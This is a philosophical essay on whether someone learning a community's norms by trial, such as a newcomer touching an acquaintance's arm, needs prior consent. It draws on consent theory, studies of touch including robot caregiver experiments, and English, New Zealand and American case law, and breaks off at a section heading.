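# The ethics of learning social norms by trial when consent cannot be had in advance

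## Acting before one can know how it will be received

Social norms are the informal rules of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. People who join a new group learn some of its norms by trial. They do something, see how others take it, and adjust. This raises an ethical problem when the trial is an act towards another person, because the learner can't know beforehand whether the act will be welcome, and so can't always obtain valid consent first. Philosophers of consent and of risk have worked on parts of the problem, which also arises in law, medicine and social psychology.

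A woman has just moved to a town. On the street she meets a man a colleague introduced her to last week, and she doesn't know whether people here touch an acquaintance's arm when they say hello. Where she grew up they did, and leaving it out seemed cold. She can find out partly by doing it. In this report she is the learner, because she acts without knowing how the act will be received and learns from the reaction. The man is the recipient. The reception is how he takes the touch, which may differ from what he lets her see. Most writing about consent deals with surgery, sex and contracts, where far more is at stake, but a touch on the arm raises many of the same questions and makes them easier to consider calmly.

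### Three things she may not know

A traveller may not know the local norm for greeting people. *Psychology of the Embrace* contrasts the Italian greeting, a hug and a kiss on each cheek, with the Japanese bow, which involves no touching, and the German handshake. She can look up national customs like these, but probably no guidebook covers whether people in a particular town touch arms, and how well they must know each other first.

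Suppose a resident tells her that they do. She still doesn't know what this man wants. Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*, had 386 British and 255 Japanese people colour in, on an outline of the body, where each person in their social circle may touch them. Strangers got the hands and nothing more. The closeness of the bond, the pleasantness of the touch and the participant's country together explained about 20% of the variation in how much of the body was open to a given person. When the researchers averaged the answers for each kind of relationship, the same three factors explained 85%. So one can predict fairly well how much people on average allow a cousin, and rather badly how much this person allows that cousin. (Country alone contributed only 0.4%, but it would be a mistake to conclude that local custom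 hardly matters. The study compared two countries on total area and did not look at greetings.)

The newcomer also may not know what people's signals mean. The philosopher Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, describes a visitor, Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand in a way that counts there as a bid. Bolinger thinks the auctioneer may record a bid unless he can tell that she doesn't understand, because what a gesture communicates depends on the community's practice, not on what Adele meant or how one onlooker reads her. The newcomer may not know whether the man who turns a shoulder towards her is inviting the touch or standing the way people here do when they talk, and she may communicate something she didn't intend with her own half-raised hand.

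Removing one kind of ignorance can leave the others in place. Even if the man's sister assured the newcomer that he likes people to touch his arm, the newcomer might still mistake a local sign of impatience for an invitation.

### What consent changes

Consent matters here because it changes what one person may do to another. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of a host who tells a visitor admiring an ornament to have it as a gift. The visitor seems to do nothing wrong by taking it home, but taking it without the host's permission would be theft.

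Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that consent cancels a duty owed to the person who gives it. Someone who wants to practise hairdressing on you owes it to you to keep their hands off your hair until you agree. Once you agree, the haircut no longer wrongs you, other things being equal, but everyone else's claims remain. According to *Consent and Normativity*, it is "nearly universally accepted" that valid consent makes an impermissible act permissible. That is a good first approximation, but it fails in Healey's case of two surgeons who consent to have sex with each other, and do so when they are due in the operating theatre to save a patient's life. Neither wrongs the other, but they are plainly doing wrong. Renzo makes the same point in *Defective Normative Powers* with the example of a borrowed car. The owner's consent releases the borrower from an obligation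 to the owner, but taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs it.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, an act of communication, or both, but on any of these views it normally comes before the act it permits. This is because having a right over your own body or property includes being entitled to expect others to hold back until they have your permission.

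The person who acts has her own reason to want consent first. Bolinger imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible if and only if the patient really and stably wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate on him. He may well be sincere, but people misjudge their own desires, and if he discovers partway through that he didn't want the operation, Beth will have done him a serious wrong. A conscientious surgeon might reasonably refuse. Prior consent removes this risk, because Beth doesn't violate Arnold's rights by operating even if he was mistaken about what he wanted. Bolinger argues that consent can protect her in this way only if it applies to future acts and she can observe it. The newcomer who reaches for the man's arm has no such consent to rely on, and learns only afterwards, if at all, whether he minded.

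It is tempting to think that if he doesn't mind, all is well. But whether someone has consented to an act, whether they welcome it and whether it harms them are separate matters:

- A host can invite someone he dislikes to his party. The guest has permission to be there, as Bolinger notes, and the host would still rather he stayed away.
- The man may be delighted by the touch on his arm although he never gave anyone leave to touch it.
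- A patient may agree to a risky experimental operation, want it very much, and die of it.
- A man lets himself into a stranger's house during working hours, naps in the bed, leaves everything as it was, and the owner never finds out. Philosophers of law use cases like this to show that an act can wrong someone without harming them.

A good reception is some evidence of what the recipient wants, and it may show that the act did no harm, but it does not show that the learner had permission.

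An act is permissible if it is not wrong, but a learner who acts wrongly can still be blameless, meaning that nobody can fairly fault her. In Bolinger's example, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form with the patient's signature on it and says he saw the patient sign. The patient never signed and doesn't agree to the operation. The doctor has excellent reason to go ahead, and no one could blame her for it, but she has still wronged the patient, who is owed compensation. Similarly, suppose two residents tell the newcomer, as a joke, that everybody here touches arms. She believes them and touches the man's arm, and he hates it. If neither custom nor anything he said gave her permission, he has a slight complaint, even though she did nothing foolish.

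A person can also be blameworthy for a permissible act. Some theorists hold that unspoken willingness is enough for permission. On their view, someone who borrows your mug without caring whether you agree does nothing impermissible if you were silently willing, but is still to blame for not caring. The distinction between blame and permissibility matters for learners because ignorance is nearly always their excuse. Their ignorance affects how harshly to judge them, but leaves open whether the recipient had grounds for complaint.

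### What she could learn without trying it

Most of this problem disappears when the newcomer can learn the norm some other way, as she often can. In *How we learn social norms*, a review of psychological research, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that newcomers begin by collecting information: they watch, read signs, take instruction and carry over what they know from similar settings. Where that information runs out, they act by trial and error. This model describes how people learn, not how they ought to, but there is also some moral reason to follow the same order, since it's hard to defend touching someone's arm as a trial if an hour of watching people in the market square would have answered the question.

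She also arrives with better guesses than she may think. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations. The relative ratings were similar everywhere, and differences between societies were relatively small. People widely agree, for instance, that kissing in a job interview is vulgar. The sample was young and included many students, and none of the behaviours was as specific as putting a hand on an acquaintance's arm. Still, the study suggests that a newcomer mostly has details left to learn.

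Watching and listening work least well for learning details. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, analyse human norms to work out what a robot would need in order to have them. They define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it. They list four kinds of evidence for a norm: explicit instruction, what people do, the consequences of what they do, and the approval or disapproval they receive.

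Instruction is the most direct of these, but people post few signs and spell out their norms in conversation even less often. The rules are also narrow. When Malle and colleagues asked people to state the prescriptions that apply in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. That figure may overstate how narrow norms are, since someone thinking about a boardroom might not mention rules that hold everywhere. Still, a newcomer can't count on one lesson covering the next situation.

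Watching people shows what they do but not what they demand of each other. On a hot day at the beach, people eat ice cream and stand in line for it, but only the queue reflects a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) makes the same point with morning tooth-brushing, which nearly everyone does and would do whether or not they expected others to. Prohibitions are even harder to detect, because people who obey them leave nothing to see. If the newcomer watches twenty greetings in which nobody touches, there may be a rule against touching, or people there may just not bother to.

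In an online game described in *Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021), 276 people collected stars alongside three computer-controlled players who either "zapped" others or refrained. Nobody told the participants what the custom was, and in the first round they adapted to whichever one they met, so people can clearly learn a norm by watching and taking part. But Hertz's models of their choices indicated that they learned faster from what the other players did than from what those players refrained from doing. Participants who had started among players whose zaps did harm failed to adapt when a new group refrained. A game with coloured squares differs considerably from a street greeting, but the results give some reason to expect that a person from a town where people touch arms will be slow to notice that people in a new town don't.

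Disapproval would tell her quickly. To see it, though, she has to wait until somebody breaks the rule, or break it herself.

Some norms apply only to some people. Malle and colleagues point out that an observer who assumed a classroom had one set of rules for everyone would conclude that the teacher keeps violating them. Norms about touch also depend on who is involved. Excluding partners, people in the British and Japanese data would let women, whether acquainted with them or strangers, touch 18% of the body on average, and men 12%. The gap was wider among female respondents. The newcomer may watch long-standing residents touch each other's arms all morning without learning whether the custom extends to someone who arrived last week.

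She can ask residents, as travellers do, and asking is the best way to learn a rule that she can't infer from people's behaviour. But residents can misjudge what those around them think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A town could likewise be full of people who dislike the arm touch but think everyone else enjoys it.

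She can rehearse the touch with a friend who has agreed to it, like the person in Healey's example who agrees to the haircut, to learn how light it should be and how long it should last. But because the friend has agreed, his reaction is weak evidence of how a man who has not agreed would react.

The ethical problem begins with what is still unknown after all this. For her, that is mainly whether the custom covers her, whether this man likes it, and whether she is reading him correctly.

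### Two opposed worries

Enfascination's blog essay *When knowing right means doing wrong* compares learning norms by trial to playing darts blindfolded at a board of unknown shape. A thud means the act was right, and a crash means it was wrong. A player who wants never to miss will throw until the first thud and then keep aiming at the same spot, doing almost no wrong but leaving most of the board unexplored. Two such players can settle on spots that don't overlap, each regarding the other's as out of bounds. A player who wants to learn the board's shape has to throw at its edges and will sometimes miss.

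If a cautious policy banned the newcomer from touching anyone who hadn't consented beforehand, she would still break the norm in a town where people expect the touch, and residents might think her unfriendly. Hertz notes that failing to adapt to a group's norms can lead to isolation and resentment. Others would lose too, because rights over our bodies, homes and privacy keep people at a distance, and Bolinger observes that many valuable relationships are impossible at that distance. A ban would burden outsiders most, since residents already know from long practice which approaches are safe. Bolinger gives strangers whose own gestures might pass for consent four options: learn the conventions, announce their ignorance, stay home, or bear the consequences of their mistakes. Announcing their ignorance can attract people who will exploit them or treat them with hostility. A strict ban would push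 many newcomers towards staying home.

The essay on darts takes the opposite view, advising people to accept being morally compromised as long as they act with care and sincerity. But a newcomer's mistakes affect other people, so this advice suits her less well than it might suit a player alone in a room. If she touches a resident's arm and he doesn't want her to, she learns from the mistake but he gets no benefit from it. If every newcomer were free to make one such attempt, the same residents of a town with many arrivals would have to put up with them repeatedly.

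## Asking first, and what it cannot settle

The newcomer could ask the man whether he minds before she reaches for his arm. What his answer would give her depends partly on which view of consent is right.

### Three accounts of consent

On the mental (or attitudinal) account, consent is a state of mind. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser 2022) lists several candidates for that state. Heidi Hurd thinks it is intending the other person to do the thing, Larry Alexander thinks it is waiving one's right to complain about it, and Peter Westen thinks it is acquiescing. On the communicative account, consent is behaviour that signals willingness, such as nodding or saying yes. Few philosophers think behaviour alone is enough, so many who require a signal hold a hybrid account, on which consent requires both the state of mind and the behaviour.

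The accounts agree as long as people show what they want, but they can disagree when the newcomer misreads the man. Suppose he would welcome the touch but hasn't shown it, and she mistakes a shift of his weight for an invitation. On the mental account she has his consent, by luck, but on the communicative and hybrid accounts she doesn't. Now suppose he holds out his elbow, which in this town counts as an invitation, but he does it from habit and would rather she left his arm alone. On a purely communicative account she has his consent. On the mental and hybrid accounts she lacks it, though nobody could blame her for thinking she has it. If he is unwilling and has signalled nothing, she has no consent on any account, however sincerely she believes she does.

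A lucky guess about consent poses a problem for the mental account. Alexander, Hurd and Westen discuss Sam, who has sex with Sue while believing there is a significant risk that she isn't consenting, though in her own mind she is. They say Sam is culpable, and the law might even punish him for an attempt, but he did not wrong Sue. Keiser replies that running an unjustified risk of wronging someone can itself wrong them. If a man points a partly loaded gun at your head and pulls the trigger, not knowing which chamber holds the bullet, you have a complaint against him even if the gun doesn't fire.

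Keiser concludes that two prohibitions apply, one against acting contrary to a person's will and another against running an unjustified risk of doing so. A willing attitude removes the first, and a signal removes the second by lowering the risk. Sometimes the risk is low without any signal. Mona wakes her partner Lisa with a kiss. Lisa welcomes it, and after years together Mona has good reason to expect that she will. Mona does nothing wrong, although on the hybrid account she lacks consent. The newcomer met this man last week and has no such history to rely on.

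Keiser cites Michael Zimmerman's objection to one way of avoiding the problem, which is to say that what a person may do depends only on the evidence she already has. On that view she would never be obliged to look for more evidence, but she plainly is when someone else's body is at risk.

### A duty to find out

In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Tom Dougherty (2018) defends an obligation of this kind without choosing between the accounts. He begins with university policies that require a clear yes, in words or otherwise, before sex. Critics who favour the mental account object that such policies condemn two nervous people who are both willing and say nothing. Dougherty accepts that this is far less serious than sex against someone's will, but still finds something wrong when one partner thinks the other is probably willing, isn't sure, and goes ahead without checking for fear of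 seeming inexperienced.

The argument starts from the idea that a responsible person does what she believes is right and also tries to find out whether her beliefs about it are true. If we have a duty to preserve the Great Barrier Reef, we ought to find out whether we are bleaching the coral, though we owe that inquiry to nobody in particular. But when an act might infringe Jane's rights, as an act that needs her consent might, we owe it to Jane to find out whether it does. If we don't check, we act as though we were prepared to go ahead without her consent, which is disrespectful even if she turns out to be willing.

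If you need someone's consent to do something, you must either refrain from doing it or adequately investigate whether they are willing. Dougherty calls this the duty of due diligence. The newcomer can fulfil it by keeping her hands at her sides, and then she need not investigate whether the man is willing.

Dougherty deliberately leaves "adequately" vague, because how much checking is enough depends on the stakes and on how burdensome further checking would be. An email is enough for borrowing a friend's car. In one example, Anya emails Brittney to ask for hers. Brittney decides that it's fine but gets distracted before she can reply, and Camila sneaks onto Brittney's account and writes back yes. Anya has done her duty, even though Brittney never told her anything, and visiting Brittney's office to check would have been excessive. Evidence of consent to sex has to be unambiguous, and Dougherty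 agrees with the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that it has to come from the partner, not from a third person. The word of the man's sister is presumably enough for a touch on the arm.

Someone who holds the mental account can accept all this, since the duty concerns how a person makes sure of consent, not what consent is. The newcomer can't learn from the duty whether touching an arm needs consent at all. But Dougherty's starting point, that we should try to find out what morality requires of us, gives her a reason to look into that too.

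Dougherty's later book, *The Scope of Consent*, gives evidence a larger role. It holds that consent covers an act only if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent as covering it, counting both the evidence the other party has and what they would have after due diligence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that this makes a duty to check for consent part of what consent is. For example, a patient might agree to a procedure in faltering English, leaving the doctor unsure whether the patient means to agree to a biopsy. We would expect the doctor to worry that the patient may not have consented, but on the book's principle the doctor should be confident that the patient has not. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes sure that the patient did mean the biopsy, the principle implies that the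 consent now covers it, although the patient has done nothing in the meantime.

Ichikawa prefers to treat diligence as a separate, secondary duty, as Dougherty did in 2018. Suppose you ask to use my back yard tomorrow to meet friends. I nod and say yes, but a passing train drowns out my words, and for all you know I said "yes, but not tomorrow". If you have your friends over without checking, Ichikawa thinks you wrong me by being cavalier about my property rights, even though you don't violate them, since you had my permission.

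The dispute makes little difference to what a learner should do. If the newcomer doesn't catch the man's mumbled answer, she should ask again on either view. The views differ if she touches him without asking again and he had in fact said yes. Ichikawa's view implies that she had his permission but was careless with it, while Dougherty's stricter view implies that she touched him without permission. Dougherty's reason is that consent has to be public enough to justify the act to the person who gave it. Still, Ichikawa's view seems the better description, because it is odd for the man's permission to depend on what she later finds out about his accent.

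### What the question costs

Asking is also something one does to another person. When she asks the man, "May I touch your arm?", he learns that she would like to and has to answer her in the street. He may find that more intrusive than the touch, and he may find it hard to say no. Asking whether she may ask doesn't avoid the problem, since that is a question too. She has to do something to him that he hasn't agreed to, and can only start with something slight.

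Asking can also change the act. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, points out that consent matters even when a robot waiter decides when to take your plate, and that it can make a neutral situation charged or a charged one neutral. A human waiter who solemnly asked permission to take each plate would make dinner tense. Sometimes asking makes the act impossible, as when Mona wants to wake Lisa with a kiss but can't ask whether she would like one without waking her.

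Dougherty considers a version of this complaint, that requiring a clear yes would make sex drab, and replies that a little awkwardness is much less bad than a mistake. Besides, people with good social skills can find out what a partner wants without ruining the moment, and those who can't are the most likely to get it wrong, so they have more reason to be cautious. The newcomer is like this second group because she lacks the local skills. Her questions will be clumsiest when she most needs to ask them. But the comparison is less decisive for her than for Dougherty's couples, since a mistake about touching someone's arm, like the awkwardness of asking, is usually minor.

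Being able to choose can also make a touch more pleasant. In *Choice enhances touch pleasantness* (Gorman, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an experimenter sat behind a curtain and stroked the arms of 23 people with a gloved hand. In some trials the participants chose where on the arm they were stroked or which colour of glove the experimenter wore. In others the choice was made for them and shown on a screen. They rated the touch as more pleasant when they had chosen, especially when they had chosen the place. All of them had already agreed to be stroked, so the study does not show how choosing whether to be touched affects pleasantness.

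### A robot nurse that spoke first

One experiment can look like evidence against asking. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), 56 people, mostly engineering students, lay one at a time on a bed in a mock hospital room next to a robot called Cody, whose hand was a flat paddle covered in towelling. They had signed a consent form and heard about the risk of undesirable contact, but they did not know that the robot was going to touch them. Cody took about seven seconds to reach over and lower the paddle onto the forearm, then wiped about 14 centimetres along the arm and back, pressing lightly, and withdrew.

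The robot made the same movements for everyone. Chen and colleagues varied whether its words suggested cleaning or comfort and whether it spoke before or after the touch, which made four groups of 14. In the cleaning groups, the people who got a warning heard "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." The others heard the same thing in the past tense afterward. The comfort groups heard "Everything will be all right, you are doing well", either before or after the touch.

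The researchers expected people to respond better with a warning, but people responded worse on nine of 11 measures. Three of those differences were statistically significant when tested individually. People who got the warning were more aroused (keyed up) and more inclined to say they would have preferred the robot not to touch them. They also reported less positive feeling, averaging 25.1 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 30.0 for people who got no warning. Only the difference in arousal remained significant after correcting for the number of measures tested.

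The warning was poor. The robot's voice broke a long silence, and three participants wrote that it startled them. Skin sensors, which gave usable readings for 40 people, showed a rise in arousal at the robot's first action, whether it spoke or moved its arm. The arm took seven seconds to arrive, which is also a kind of warning, so the "no warning" groups had a quieter one. Half of the people in the "warning" groups heard comforting words that never mentioned touch, so the robot's speech gave them no notice that it was about to touch them. Shiomi, Hirano and colleagues (2020), in *Gaze-Height and Speech-Timing Effects on Feeling Robot-Initiated Touches*, found the reverse, that people preferred a robot to speak before touching them. The experiment with Cody is therefore weak evidence about warnings in general.

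We would learn little about asking even from a solid result, because Cody never asked participants for permission. Asking, unlike warning, lets a person's answer decide whether the action happens. Cody's arm would come down whatever the participant thought of the announcement, unless an experimenter pressed the stop button. Chen and colleagues suggest that hearing the robot's intentions may have made people apprehensive, which would be understandable, since they had just learned what was about to happen and had no say in it.

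A preference for no warning also does not show that consent is unnecessary. A patient who has agreed to an injection may not want to hear exactly when the needle is coming, but she has already consented, and her preference is about how the nurse should proceed. An average does not settle what one may do to a particular person either, since 11 of the 28 people who got no warning said afterwards that they would have liked one. Even if some of the others enjoyed the wipe more because it was unannounced, their enjoyment does not mean they gave permission.

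### What a yes leaves open

The experiment showed more clearly that the purpose of the touch mattered. In the comfort groups, 10 of 28 people agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with 1 of 28 in the cleaning groups. *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, by Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, found a similar gap among people who watched videos of a robot with a patient. On a nine-point scale of appropriateness, they rated its touch 7.3 when it was taking his temperature and 4.5 when it was comforting him.

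Asking first can fail because a question has to describe the act, and the learner may not know which feature of it matters. Someone who asked Cody's patients "May I wipe your forearm with a soft cloth?" would have described the contact accurately but left out what bothered most of those who minded. The newcomer may think the issue is whether to touch the man's arm, but he may object to her doing it in front of his mother-in-law, or before she has greeted the older man beside him. He could say yes to her question and still be dismayed by what she does.

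The newcomer can't solve this by listing everything. Ichikawa argues this against Dougherty's book, using the example of a doctor who trained abroad, holds a domestic licence and works among xenophobic patients. If consent covers only what the evidence shows a patient means to permit, the doctor would have to ask each patient whether they object to a foreign degree, and treating anyone whose view was still unclear would be assault. Ichikawa finds that implausible even when the patient does have the prejudice. It seems more reasonable to expect a person to mention the features she has some reason to think will matter. This helps the newcomer less than it would help a resident, because she has little idea which features will matter.

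The recipient may not know either. Six of Chen and colleagues' participants remarked that the touch was lighter or gentler than they had expected, and one was surprised to feel calmer afterwards. Experiencing it once didn't settle the matter. Everyone let the robot touch them a second time, and their positive feeling fell from 27.6 to 22.9, though the long waits and repeated questionnaires probably account for some of the drop. If the man answers "I don't know, nobody has ever asked me that", his answer may be accurate.

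If he says yes and turns out to dislike it, she still had his permission, like the surgeon in Bolinger's example. But his yes doesn't reliably predict whether he will like it. If he says "I don't know", she has neither permission nor a reliable prediction, and she shouldn't treat his answer as a yes. She could offer something smaller, such as a brief touch on the sleeve, and let him decide about that.

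### Which acts call for a question

How much these limits matter depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easy it is to ask. They do not excuse failing to ask before surgery or sex with a new partner. Asking may be awkward and the answer may not settle everything, but going ahead against someone's will is so much worse that one has to ask anyway, probably more than once.

A learner in a place she doesn't know should ask before picking up somebody's baby, feeling a pregnant woman's belly, or photographing a person at prayer. These are among the many lesser acts where mistakes still matter and a few words would prevent most of them. When she considers the drawbacks of asking, she should give little weight to her own embarrassment, since she is the one who stands to learn, and more to the trouble her question gives the other person.

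Touching the man's arm when he doesn't want it would usually cause him only a moment's discomfort, and a formal question might cause about as much. The case for asking is therefore weak unless she has a particular reason for doubt, such as his having just stepped back from someone else who reached for him. But she may not know that his religion forbids touch from women outside his family, or that his shoulder is injured, and in either case even a light touch may be a serious matter.

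That is a reason to look for less burdensome ways of asking. She can put her hand out partway and wait, and the man can answer by leaning in or staying where he is. Cody's arm could only warn people because it kept coming. The gesture works as a question only if they both read it the same way, and the newcomer doesn't yet know how people here read it.

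## What shared conventions permit without asking

Residents stop friends in the street, shake hands, squeeze past people on the bus and tap a stranger's shoulder to return a dropped glove, all without asking first. A standing permission is one that convention gives for ordinary acts like these. The newcomer wants to know whether such a permission covers the touch on the man's arm.

Whether the newcomer may put a hand on the man's shoulder without asking depends partly on their relationship. Räty (2024), in *The Value of Uptake*, observes that friends and close acquaintances may usually touch each other this way while strangers may not, and that these conventions vary between cultures. Räty also argues that such permissions partly make up a relationship. Someone who gives the person they are dating a key to their flat, and tells them to come and go as they please, takes the relationship a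 step further. The newcomer's touch may likewise suggest that she and the man are closer than they are after a week's acquaintance, and he may mind that suggestion more than the touch itself.

Convention could permit the touch by giving a meaning to something he does, so that holding out his elbow counts as consenting. It could also allow acquaintances to touch each other's arms regardless of what he does. Bolinger's theory is about permissions that people signal, whereas judges have mostly dealt with contact that nobody had signalled permission for.

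### Why consent has to be visible

In Bolinger's imagined world without consent, Beth might reasonably refuse to operate on Arnold. Adding consent to that world wouldn't help if consent were a private state of mind. Even if Arnold signed a form and said that he understood the risks, he might not be in that state of mind, and Beth couldn't check. Operating would still risk wronging him seriously, so she might refuse, which would leave him without the surgery he wants. Bolinger calls this problem normative opacity, because people can't see the facts that determine what they may do.

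Because people can't see into each other's minds, they can wrong each other even when everyone means well. Acting on good evidence can spare them blame, but they may still wrong someone. They also need a fair way to decide who bears the loss when a sign misleads them.

Bolinger treats consent the way we treat promises. If you promise to pay a friend on Friday, you owe the money then even if you secretly never meant to commit yourself. Promises would be of little use if your friend had to read your mind before relying on one. Similarly, communicating that you consent is enough to give permission, as long as you don't take it back and the other person has no good evidence that you didn't mean it. Bolinger takes no side between the mental, communicative and hybrid accounts in the usual case, where people mean what they signal, but adds that the signal also gives permission when they don't mean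 it. If the man holds out his elbow from habit in a town where that invites a touch, he has consented to being touched there.

Many philosophers think that nobody can give up a right without intending to. To make the idea acceptable, Bolinger sets two conditions on what can count as a signal:

- PUBLICITY: it must be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent to the act in question. Something is public knowledge when most members know it and reasonably expect the others to know it, even if a few don't.
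- BURDENS: every member must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue cost. The relevant cost is what someone would give up, over a whole life, by avoiding the behaviour whenever they don't consent.

If you tell your flatmate they can take your car for the weekend, and where to find the key, you can't complain when you come home to an empty parking space. Everyone knows what those words mean, and you could easily have kept quiet, so the permission counts even if you were hardly thinking when you gave it. But the man gives no publicly known signal when he shifts his weight. If the newcomer takes this as an invitation and touches his arm, then on Bolinger's view she wrongs him, however sensible her reasons for reading him that way.

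The meaning of a signal also depends on its setting. In parts of the American Midwest, a siren at 11 on a Tuesday morning is a test of the tornado alarm, and at any other time it means a tornado. A man's elbow could be an invitation when he has stopped to chat but mean nothing when he is moving a shopping bag to his other hand.

How clear the signal has to be depends on what happens if it misleads. Bolinger holds that one may not rely on a weaker signal when a mistake would be grave and would mostly harm the other person, and a much stronger signal is easy to get. Friendliness and apparent flirting are some evidence that a person would agree to intimacy, but asking would give far better evidence, so it is wrong to go ahead on those signs alone. One could also derive this from Dougherty's duty of due diligence. David Archard, a philosopher Bolinger quotes, similarly thinks it unreasonable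 to act on a convention alone if people dispute it, relying on it could do great harm, and one could have checked directly. The newcomer's convention may well be disputed, but a touch on the arm rarely does great harm.

For small acts Bolinger accepts looser signals, because an easy way of agreeing is useful and people can usually correct mistakes. That makes it easier to consent by accident to lending your car than to an operation. But the argument for visible consent is also weaker for small acts. Beth might refuse to operate for fear of doing Arnold a grave wrong, whereas hardly anyone would stop greeting people for fear of doing them a tiny one. Visible signals are still very convenient for someone who greets thirty people a day and can't investigate each person's state of mind. That convenience is a reason to have the convention, but a weaker reason to insist that a person who didn't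 mean to consent has consented, and weaker still if that person had no idea they were signalling anything.

### Contact that nobody signals for

People often give no sign of whether they consent. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes the legal theorist Scott Hershovitz on tapping a stranger on the shoulder. Someone standing on a street corner, unaware of you, has done nothing to suggest that you have their permission, but Hershovitz thinks you should conclude that you don't need it.

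English judges have reached a similar view. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), a police officer who wanted to question a woman took hold of her arm without any right to arrest her. The woman retaliated, and a court convicted her of assaulting the officer. On her appeal, the judges said that any touching, however slight, may be battery, which is the use of unlawful force on someone. But they excepted contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life". Nobody can complain of jostling in a supermarket or on a busy street, and a guest at a party cannot complain if somebody seizes his hand in friendship or, within reason, slaps his back. The traditional explanation was that people who go out among others impliedly consent to such contact. The judges noted that it had become more common to treat it as a general exception, which avoids having to infer consent from a person's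 mere presence.

The exception covers touching someone to get their attention, with no more force than that requires. The judges cited an old case in which a constable tapped a man on the shoulder with his staff. The exception does not cover restraint, so the officer had acted unlawfully by holding the woman's arm. It also may not cover someone who keeps touching a person who is obviously ignoring them. The judges set no maximum number of touches, but they thought a lost or distressed person could surely touch someone's sleeve a second time, and perhaps more, if they got no response. In other cases, they thought it depends on whether the persistence goes beyond generally acceptable standards. The newcomer would get some extra latitude if she were lost and needed directions, but wanting to find out how people here say hello is a much weaker reason to touch someone who has just ignored her.

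The High Court of New Zealand considered a touch very like hers in *Cooney v Police* (2025). The appellant, who prefers the name Gunn, was waiting for friends at Auckland airport with a microphone and a cameraman. An airport employee came over to ask whether they had permission to film, then turned to speak to the cameraman. Gunn said "Excuse me" and briefly touched the employee's upper arm. The employee told Gunn not to touch her. The trial judge convicted Gunn of assault, partly on the view that the conversation had already turned hostile and that Gunn could not have believed the employee consented. The appeal judge watched the recording several times, found Gunn polite though assertive, and set the conviction aside.

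A touch can be lawful even though the recipient dislikes it and says so at once. The High Court of New Zealand also accepted that circumstances might make a normally acceptable touch unacceptable. The two judges disagreed about whether they had done so in this case, even though both knew the country's manners and could replay the encounter, which a newcomer cannot do with hers.

Gunn's touch came before the objection, but in the High Court of Justice's *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), an English man had touched his partner despite her objection. Marland found her walking home drunk along a road at night. By his own account he wanted her to be safe, so he grabbed her by both shoulders to take her to his car, about six feet away, although he knew that she didn't want to go. When he let go, she fell. Magistrates convicted him of assault, and on appeal his lawyer argued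 that an actual refusal doesn't automatically rule out implied consent. The judge disagreed, holding that no question of implied consent arose because Marland knew his partner was unwilling, and that he couldn't override her refusal by deciding what was best for her. His lawyer argued that we may surely stop a person from jumping off a high building. The judge accepted that there might be such cases, but thought defence of another was the more likely justification.

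English criminal law is more forgiving of people who don't know. The judge in Marland's case quoted an earlier ruling, *R v Williams*, that if a defendant mistakenly believes the other person is consenting, the court must judge him on the facts as he believes them to be. The belief need not be reasonable, though a court is less likely to accept that an absurd belief is sincere. American civil courts are stricter. In Simons's example, Boris keeps kissing his date over her repeated protests because he honestly thinks she doesn't mean them. He is liable to her because a reasonable person would not have thought so. An honest mistake could therefore protect the newcomer from a criminal conviction in England but leave her open to a civil claim in the United States. Neither result settles whether the man had a moral complaint.

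American lawyers have used "implied consent" for so many different things that a 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* urged courts to say which kind they mean. Simons, who led the drafting, separates actual consent, which is willingness, from two substitutes. Consent is apparent when the actor reasonably believes that the other person is willing. If someone at a business meeting shakes your hand before you can react, and you hate it, most courts would rely on apparent consent. Consent is presumed when the actor knows that the other person hasn't agreed but is justified in going ahead anyway and has no reason to think they would refuse. A woman in a cinema relies on presumed consent when she taps a stranger's shoulder from behind to ask her to turn off her phone, and so does someone who takes their date's hand for the first time after a pleasant dinner.

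If the newcomer touched the man's arm unannounced, she would have to rely on presumed consent, and a local custom would be a large part of her justification. Geisinger (2021), in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right*, reports that the draft ties this justification to "prevailing social norms", and that people disagree about whether courts already follow such a rule. The drafters also warned against presuming consent from a reliable guess about what people generally want. That warning is sensible for touch, because the British and Japanese data predicted averages much better than individuals. Simons thinks she can no longer rely on the custom with the man once he objects to it.

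A few kinds of physical contact are lawful even when the person touched has objected. In one of Simons's examples, Tony boards a crowded bus and shouts that nobody may touch him. The driver asks everyone to move back, and Ben brushes against Tony as he passes. Ben isn't liable. An early draft attributed this to consent "implied in law", which is a strange description of someone shouting that he doesn't consent. The American Law Institute's 2019 draft instead treats some minor and clearly justifiable contact as lawful without genuine consent. According to LexBlog (2026), the Restatement has since been adopted, and Simons now argues for dropping implied-in-law consent altogether. Ben's justification doesn't apply to the newcomer, since she can say hello without touching anyone.

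### When people can't read each other's signals

All of this works best among people who share the conventions, and the newcomer and the man may not.

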